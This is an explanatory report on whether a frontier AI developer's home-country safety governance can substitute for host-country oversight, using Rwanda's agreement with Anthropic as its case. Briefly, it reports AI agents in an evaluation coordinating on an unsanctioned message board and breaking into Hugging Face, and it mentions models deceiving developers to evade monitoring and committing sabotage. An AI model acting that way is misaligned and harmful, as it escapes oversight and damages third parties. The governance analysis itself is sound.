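# Can a developer's home-country AI safety governance substitute for host-country oversight?

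## What does it mean for one country's oversight to stand in for another's?

Regulatory recognition is a decision by one country to let another country's rules or oversight count in place of its own, or alongside them. Governments have used it for decades in finance, aviation, medicines, food and data protection, where a firm or product that one country supervises reaches people in another. AI raises the same problem because a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable models, and people in nearly every country use them. A developer's home country is the one where it has its headquarters and where authorities mainly supervise it. A host country is any other country where people use its models. Most countries are only hosts, and their governments must decide how much to rely on what the home authorities and the company already do.

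Rwanda is such a host. In February 2026 its government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that builds the Claude models. Developer teams across Rwandan government institutions are to use Claude and its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic is also to support the Ministry of Health's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work on malaria and maternal mortality. The memorandum includes an earlier education agreement, which provided 2,000 Claude licences for teachers. No company in Rwanda trains models of this kind. Anthropic applies one safety policy to its models wherever people use them. Developers often publish such group-level safety policies as "frontier safety frameworks".

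Of the instruments described in the United Nations Development Programme's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026), the most relevant to checking Claude are a 2021 law on personal data and privacy and the 2023 National AI Policy. The policy authorises the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority to act against systems that breach its ethical guidelines, though a policy is a weaker legal basis than a statute for an order to a foreign company. In finance, Rwigamba, Mukama and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, found no legislation specific to AI. On 8 June 2026 the Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, the country's first institution dedicated to AI, which is responsible for promoting adoption and investment as well as for governance, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The government is also a customer and can stop using Claude.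 But when Anthropic announced the memorandum, it described licences, training and technical support, and mentioned no right for Rwanda to test unreleased models or read safety records. Rwandan authorities also cannot compel answers from the people who could explain those records, since they work mostly in the United States, where an American authority with the right statute could.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest current level of capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, usually something dangerous. For example, testers might have the model attempt a series of computer break-ins and count how many it completes. They may switch off its safeguards first, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A training-compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the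 number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of adjustable parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, so two countries that both use compute thresholds can differ on whether their rules cover this model.

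### Six forms of recognition

Regulators have no settled vocabulary for relying on another country's oversight. In 2019 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) treated substituted compliance as one way to soften a regime in which the host keeps direct oversight. In 2020 it used "deference" to cover substituted compliance, recognition and much else. Medical device regulators, in IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), use "recognition" only for accepting another authority's decision with little or no review. WHO's safety manual *Covid-19 vaccines* puts mutual recognition at the end of its scale of reliance. In *The Magnificent Seven*, a 2024 survey of the terms used in finance, the barrister Jonathan Foster could not tell whether everyone using the same word meant the same thing. Any single ordering of these forms is therefore a simplification,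 and real arrangements mix them.

| Form, weakest first | What the host accepts | Who inspects | Who punishes | Who can refuse entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Documents and warnings | Host, often with home's help | Host | Host |
| Reliance | Home's assessment, as evidence | Host, using home's work | Host | Host |
| Substituted compliance | Obedience to a comparable home rule | Host and home | Host and home | Host |
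| Equivalence | Home's rules and supervision | Mainly home | Mainly home; host if a firm breaks its conditions | Host, by withholding or withdrawing the finding |
| Mutual recognition | Home's approvals, in both directions | Mainly home | Home first; host keeps its own law | Host, within the agreed terms |
| Full deference | Home's licence as if it were the host's own | Home | Home, with narrow exceptions | Home, in effect |

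Where countries only share information, a foreign firm registers and obeys the same rules as a local one. The host regulator has full legal powers over the firm, but IOSCO (2015) surveyed 37 regulators and found that some had trouble using these powers because the law of the firm's own country limited or barred direct access to books, records and staff. For this reason, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, will not register a foreign clearing house until the home regulator has agreed in a memorandum to share information and cooperate. Such memoranda are not binding in international law, as Foster points out, so they depend on both sides' continued willingness to cooperate.

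Reliance means using another regulator's work as evidence while still making one's own decision. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority offers a shorter review for medical devices that one of its chosen foreign authorities has already approved. The manufacturer supplies proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file, and the device's intended use must be essentially the same as that of the version approved abroad. According to IMDRF, the Singapore authority can ask for more and makes the final decision. Checking for a match would be awkward with an AI model, because developers often change models and their safeguards, and the host would have to know that the version on offer is the one the home authority examined.

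Under substituted compliance, the host accepts conduct as well as evidence, so a firm can meet a host rule by obeying a comparable home rule. Foreign dealers in swaps, a type of derivative, must register with the CFTC once their business passes certain thresholds, but they can satisfy some of its requirements by following their own country's. They remain registered, and the CFTC can still inspect and punish them. According to IOSCO, the CFTC compared individual requirements rather than whole regimes because many of the foreign regimes were still unfinished, much as AI law is now. Foster describes a more generous scheme that Tafara and Peterson proposed in 2007 for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Even that scheme would have let the SEC keep pursuing fraud by the foreign exchanges and brokers it exempted from registration.

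Equivalence is a formal finding about a country, and that country's firms benefit from it. By 2023 the European Commission had made such findings in finance for 39 countries. The host acts alone and can attach conditions. Australia exempted foreign financial firms from its licence if their home regime was "sufficiently equivalent", but only for business with wholesale clients, and only if they accepted the jurisdiction of Australian courts. When IOSCO reported, 638 firms were using the exemption. A host can also find a country equivalent and still supervise the firms it is most concerned about. In Britain, the Treasury first decides whether a country's regime for clearing houses is equivalent, and the Bank of England then sorts the individual clearing houses by their importance to the financial system. Home authorities mainly supervise the less important ones. Foster explains that the Bank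 leaves supervision of the systemically important ones to the home authority only if it makes a further decision to do so.

Under mutual recognition, each country relies on the other's oversight. Since 2008, a company lawfully offering securities in Australia or New Zealand has been able to offer them in the other country using a single disclosure document prepared under home rules. In a little over five years, Australian issuers made 1,035 offers into New Zealand, and New Zealand issuers made 80 into Australia. IOSCO found that under such arrangements each regulator keeps full authority to enforce its own law, while the home regulator remains the primary supervisor. Mutual recognition suits Rwanda badly because a country with no frontier developer has no approvals to offer in exchange. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, whom Foster quotes, thought bilateral mutual recognition in finance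 could work only between states with very close levels of market development and similar regulatory capacities.

Full deference is rare outside federations and the European Union. Under the EU's "passport", a financial firm with a licence from one member state can do business in all the others. The host country can do little to keep such a firm out or challenge its licence, and often has to take its concerns to the home regulator first, though it enforces some conduct rules against local branches. The system depends on common legislation and a central European authority, and IOSCO doubted that others could easily reproduce them.

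A host can reach a similar result by doing nothing. Some countries exempt foreign suppliers from certain rules without looking at how their home countries supervise them. Foster's comparison of techniques marks trust and deference as not applicable to these exemptions. A foreign AI developer in a country without an AI statute is in roughly the same position. It can enter freely even if nobody in the host government has formed an opinion of the home country's oversight.

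### Rules, supervision and company policy

Suppose Rwanda concluded that it could trust American oversight of Claude. It might have in mind the statutes that apply to Anthropic, the work American officials do under those statutes, or the safety policy Anthropic wrote for itself, and it would need different evidence for each.

Statutes are the easiest to judge, since a lawyer in the host country can read them. To judge supervision, the host needs to know how many inspectors there are, what they have examined, and what happened to firms that broke the rules. Some financial regulators in IOSCO's survey treated the foreign authority's supervisory oversight as an important measure, while others did not assess it at all. In its 2014 review of derivatives regulation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described authorities that did compare foreign oversight and enforcement. A host short of staff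 can rely on an assessment by the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, but, as IOSCO observed, it cannot verify the quality of that assessment.

A company policy is different again, because the company writes it, interprets it and can usually rewrite it. Suppose a home country's law requires developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The host can find that law sound without knowing whether any official has looked at the developer's test results. Even if an official has, and found that the developer kept every promise, the policy might cover only catastrophes, such as help in making biological weapons, and not whether the model gives a nurse the wrong dose in Kinyarwanda. Nor can the host infer from a developer's good practice that home-country law requires it. A careful developer might test its medical answers in Kinyarwanda voluntarily, which would give Rwanda some evidence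 about that company this year but very little about the next American developer to arrive.

So when a host country finds another country's oversight equivalent, it should state which of these it examined. A finding based only on statutes doesn't show whether anyone enforces them, and a finding based on a company's good record holds only while the company's policy and management stay the same.

### Why a host might accept foreign oversight, and why it might not

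The first argument for recognition is that it avoids duplicate oversight. The Australian securities regulator surveyed ten firms that had used its arrangement with New Zealand, and those that could estimate their savings put them at about 55 to 95 per cent of costs. For AI, scarce expertise is probably the stronger reason. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer think host countries, which they call "deployer states", can regulate the local businesses that adapt foreign models. They expect much more difficulty with the developers, who know far more about their models than any regulator does and compete with regulators for the same few specialists. A host that accepts competent work from elsewhere can assign its own experts to local uses. Arranging recognition also takes staff time, however. IOSCO reported that, for one agreement with the SEC, the Australian regulator had a senior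 staff member do two and a half months of full-time desk work and then sent an executive to the United States for another month.

The plainest objection to recognition is that the home regulator answers to other voters. An American official who overlooks a harm to Americans may have to explain it to Congress or a state legislature, but nobody in Kigali can hold that official to account when the harm falls on Rwandans. Dependence can also erode the skills a host needs to notice problems. APACMed (2026), a medical-technology trade group that favours reliance, reported that participants in its workshop were concerned that reviewers might lose skills. Rwandan politicians have framed the wider issue as one of standing. According to Whitehead (2026), in *'A Market, Not a Participant'*, Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva proposed three questions for telling whether a country takes part in the AI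 economy or merely buys from it. Rwanda's 2023 policy gave roughly 70 per cent of its substantive content to skills. Moses Mugisha, writing in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), called that deliberate, arguing that officials have to understand an AI system before they can write rules for it.

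## What stands behind a developer's safety policy in its home country?

A Rwandan official who wants to know how Anthropic limits the dangers of Claude can start with the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, and it covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with other harms elsewhere, for example in its usage policy.

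### What the policies contain

Anthropic organises the policy around four capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it thinks a model calls for stronger precautions. A model reaches the lowest if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches a higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out damaging sabotage. The fourth covers models that could automate research, though for now Anthropic tests only whether they could automate AI research.

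Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Applying the definition takes judgement because the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

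To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic writes an argument based on capability evaluations and other evidence. It does not fix in advance which tests will settle the question. It publishes its argument every three to six months in a Risk Report, with some passages removed. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued in eight numbered claims that its models were unlikely to commit serious sabotage. One was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities. The report also contains Claude's review of this assessment.

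Anthropic promises to keep or improve several existing safeguards against weapons misuse, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether a release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

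OpenAI's internal decisions follow its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A model with "high" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model with "critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of staff advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, based on its own tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development.

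The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. OpenAI (2026) presented it as explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. The manipulation category probably reflects the EU code more than California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, finds large-scale manipulation in the EU code but in none of the American state bills. So a host with a large market can change what a developer writes into a document that applies everywhere.

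Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar in design. The September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and models that might resist human control, and adds one for harmful manipulation. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a written case for its safety before releasing it to the public.

According to CSIS, these similarities arose because the same few companies and many of the same experts helped shape both the laws and the policies. The stricter American bills failed, and the ones that became law resembled what the companies already did. For a host, agreement between a company's policy and its home law is therefore weak evidence that either is adequate.

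### How a company changes its promises

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company doesn't need a regulator's consent, but it has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

The most important change so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could use interim measures to reduce the risk until the required safeguards were ready. The February rewrite loosened the commitment much further. It separates what Anthropic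 will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be right, but a foreign regulator that had relied on the earlier commitment would have lost it that day, with no say in the decision. OpenAI has reserved a similar freedom to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews reported in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

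Smaller changes are frequent. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Some changes strengthened the policy, such as one in April that let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Others are harder to classify. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that a longer one would avoid rushed work. Outsiders know of these lapses because Anthropic (2026) disclosed them in its public log of changes.

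A company can also do more than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). People in Rwanda benefit from such a pause as much as Americans do, but they would have no more right than Americans to have it continue.

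### What American law makes binding

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). These large developers must write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

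Under the statute, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework. This turns a promise into a legal duty, but the penalty for breaking it is fairly small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that the heavier duties cover.

California can enforce only the framework that a company publishes under SB 53, which may not be the policy that foreign officials have read. Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53 compliance and calls its better-known policy voluntary. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. To learn which promises a Californian court could enforce, a host country has to compare the SB 53 framework line by line with the policy its officials have read.

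California's officials can check whether a framework exists, whether it covers the required subjects and whether incident reports arrive on time. If a whistleblower or an accident gives them evidence, they can also ask whether the company did what it promised. They do not choose the capability thresholds, run the tests or approve the release, so a developer could comply by publishing modest promises and keeping them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature left out several features of an earlier, vetoed bill, including annual independent audits and a required means of shutting a model down.

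Some of the most capable models may also fall below the threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, only three models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI and OpenAI. Outside estimates are rough, and California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Even so, a model near the frontier may not be subject to home law.

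New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was originally stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and provided for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026, which went further than the New York and California laws on outside evaluation.

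| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

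The audit duty in Illinois matters most to a foreign regulator because it requires a developer to let someone else examine its work. CSIS notes that Illinois also places duties on the evaluators. Legislators in California and New York each considered a similar requirement but removed it, in New York after fierce opposition.

The federal government could override state AI laws such as SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal statute that would override them. Congress might replace SB 53 with something weaker after a host country had accepted it as adequate.

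### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, mainly for national security risks. This testing goes deeper than anything the state laws require officials to do, but it depends on the companies' consent.

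In 2026 it briefly looked as though this might change. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of an order under which powerful models would reach the public only after going through a process and being "proven safe". The order that Trump signed in June set up a voluntary framework instead. A White House official told Semafor that the government had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish it (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Unless it does, a foreign regulator that hears a model has passed American testing cannot check what the test was meant to cover.

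In September six companies signed a further accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The US government can act much more forcefully when it sees a threat to national security. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The government that oversees Anthropic could therefore also interrupt services that a host-country ministry builds on Claude.

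### China's rules for its own developers

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Unlike the United States, China examines many services before the public can use them. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can demand explanations of the training data and of how the algorithm works. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had required Alibaba, Moonshot and other developers to submit their models for a review in which officials tested the models' answers to many questions.

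Much of this testing concerned politics. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", prohibit discrimination and protect personal data. Violations can lead to warnings, orders to correct the fault and suspension of the service. But the measures set no thresholds for help with biological weapons or for automated research, so a developer's own decisions matter most on these subjects, which are the main ones in Anthropic's policy.

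Article 2 of the measures explicitly excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot and Alibaba have both released model weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. If a hospital in Kigali downloads these weights and builds a service with them, the measures do not govern that service, and the developer may never learn that it exists. The hospital might still learn something from the Chinese review of the original chatbot, but only if the weights match the version that officials tested.

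Chinese researchers have themselves described verification as a weak point in most countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a writing group based mainly in Beijing, assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. Experts from Alibaba contributed to the report, so the proposal is at least familiar to one of the companies it would bind.

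### Outside assessors inside the companies

The closest outside scrutiny of American developers in 2026 has come from private organisations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

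OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it explained that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what this kind of access can achieve. METR read a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the review's conclusions depended on the missing material.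 A foreign reader can therefore see that an informed outsider disagreed with the company, and roughly how much of the evidence is missing.

Five days later Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November in which the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what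 the policy means. The prospectus also has strong home-country law behind it, because investors can sue over misleading statements, but that law does not directly protect people who use the model.

The assessors get access through agreements with the companies, and they cannot block a release. Anthropic's policy also provides for a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but this review does not cover whether the outcome was safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. Until a legislature acts, a host country that relies on the assessors' reports depends on access that the developer chose to give.

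### A first test in court, and the position of people abroad

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

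The suit is a good test of home enforcement because it concerns what happened during a developer's internal evaluation, which a foreign regulator would struggle to investigate. Californian lawyers can seek internal records and question staff under oath. But the state acted four months after the break-in, and the case is less than three weeks old. For now, it shows only that a home authority is willing to sue a leading developer. Other countries would learn much more about whether OpenAI's safeguards had matched its promises from a judgment, or from a settlement with published facts.

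It is less certain that such enforcement would help people abroad. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't limit deaths and injuries to Americans, so a mass poisoning in Kigali could qualify. But California's attorney general would still decide whether to sue, and any penalty would go to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical incidents from the public. Rwanda's health ministry could try to submit one, but the law gives the ministry no right to an investigation. From January 2027, the office will publish annual summaries of incidents without naming the companies, so Rwandan officials might read that a developer had lost control of a model and be unable to tell whether their own ministries were using it.

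This system does not cover smaller harms, wherever they happen. A single death from a wrong dose would fall far below the 50 casualties in the state laws and the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. An American family might sue under ordinary liability law, but a Rwandan family would first have to persuade a court that it could hear a claim against a company in San Francisco.

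## Does any AI law already accept another government's oversight?

Three American states have AI laws under which a developer could meet some state duties by complying with a comparable federal standard. Lawyers call these provisions interoperability clauses. They are a form of substituted compliance because the state keeps its power to punish, but they cover only federal standards. These states, the EU, South Korea and Japan do not let a frontier developer meet its safety duties by complying with another country's law.

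### How California's clause works

California's SB 53 lets frontier developers follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of the state's own, under section 22757.13(h) to (j) (text published by Counsel Stack). The state rule gives developers 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

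The office first has to adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal requirements for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The office doesn't have to designate a document that meets these conditions.

A developer that wants to use the designated standard then tells the office so. After that, California treats the developer as complying with its reporting rules, but only to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer falls short of that standard, it has violated California law.

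California law can make voluntary federal advice binding. Suppose Department of Commerce guidance advised developers to report incidents within ten days. Ignoring it would break no federal law. But if California had designated the guidance and a developer had declared that it would follow it, reporting on the twelfth day would violate state law, even though California's own rule allows 15 days.

The statute does not define "substantially equivalent". Deadlines are easy to compare, but a federal rule could be stricter than California's on timing and weaker on scope. For example, it might require reports within three days instead of 15 but cover only incidents in which somebody died, which would exclude a model that deceived its developer and hurt nobody. The clause gives the office no method for weighing a stricter deadline against a narrower scope.

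The office also compares only the written requirements. It does not have to find that federal officials read the reports, have enough staff or ever penalise anyone. California can tolerate this gap because its attorney general can still sue. A bigger weakness is that a federal standard can qualify even if developers send no reports to California, so the state could be enforcing a standard without routinely seeing the evidence. The office's annual public summary would also be less complete, since it covers only incidents that the office has reviewed.

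A developer can withdraw its declaration at any time. The office must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, and developers must then follow California's rule again. The clause sets no schedule for rechecking the standard and no deadline for revoking the designation. If the federal government weakened its rule in March and California revoked the designation in September, a developer that followed the weaker rule in between would have a good argument that it had complied throughout.

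### The New York and Illinois versions

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains almost the same clause, but it also requires a developer that reports under a federal standard to send New York a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. New York's own deadline is 72 hours, so a federal rule with a ten-day deadline could qualify in California but not in New York.

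Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, as New York does. Under section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, a federal standard qualifies only if it also addresses catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's and requires comparable independent audits.

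| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duties that a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
| Must the federal standard require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the state agency designate a standard that qualifies? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state get copies of federal reports? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
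| What the agency must do if the standard no longer qualifies | Revoke the designation | Revoke the designation | Issue updated guidance |

Because of the audit condition, a federal scheme that relied only on voluntary test agreements could not replace the Illinois rules, however thorough the tests were. It is less clear how much of the rules a qualifying scheme would replace. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the Illinois clause as covering safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The statute refers more broadly to complying "with this Act", and the Act also protects whistleblowers. Illinois could still argue that a developer gets credit only for what the federal standard requires.

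Illinois also has a weaker termination provision. In California and New York, a developer's protection ends when the state revokes the designation. The Illinois text ends it only when the developer withdraws its declaration. If Congress later dropped an audit requirement, the agency would have to update its guidance, but a developer that had already made its declaration could argue that it was still covered. The agency would presumably answer that a standard loses its designation when it no longer qualifies.

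No state appears to have designated anything yet. On 1 September 2026, Morrison Foerster described designation as a future step and noted that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework. The White House finished a voluntary framework by August but has not published it, so it would be hard to assess. New York's and Illinois's laws also do not take effect until January.

These clauses are weak evidence that the states trust federal supervision, because the states wrote them at least partly to protect their own laws. An American court can find that a federal law displaces a state law even if Congress never said so, for example because a company could not easily obey both. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make such a finding less likely, since a state can remove the conflict by accepting the federal rule. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly overrode state law,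 as the White House has recommended.

### OpenAI's request that California accept European rules

OpenAI had asked California for something much broader. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before the letter that it would sign the Code, and it already had a testing agreement with CAISI.

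Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements like those California was considering, so a separate state regime would duplicate them. Lehane also argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, especially tests that required sensitive information or national security expertise. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that differing state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and that Chinese companies would benefit because they were unlikely to obey state laws.

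The point about expertise is strong, because CAISI tests models and California's emergency office does not. But Lehane asked the state to give credit for signing, a much easier condition than the one in SB 53. A company can sign a code and then break it, or let CAISI test a model and do nothing about the results. Under the clause California adopted, a developer gets credit only to the extent that it meets the designated standard.

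The European rules on incident reporting might have come close to meeting California's test. The Code's safety chapter sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and covers incidents that cause a single death. It does not as clearly cover a deceptive model that has not yet hurt anyone. California would also have needed a way to obtain the reports developers sent to Brussels.

The legislature did not accept the European half of the proposal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 11 September bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a power to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents, and suggests that this could lead to a national standard for reporting incidents. The statute contains no equivalent power for foreign rules. A testing agreement between OpenAI and CAISI would not qualify for designation on its own either, because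 it is a contract with one company, not a law, regulation or guidance document.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented the clause as a way to spare businesses duplicate requirements. If national standards were adopted, he wanted the legislature to align state law with them while keeping SB 53's "high bar". He did not mention the EU's Code.

Foreign standards can still influence what Californian law requires. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), the state's Department of Technology must also consider such standards when it recommends updates to the law each year. A developer can therefore cite the EU Code in its Californian framework, but it gets no exemption for following the Code.

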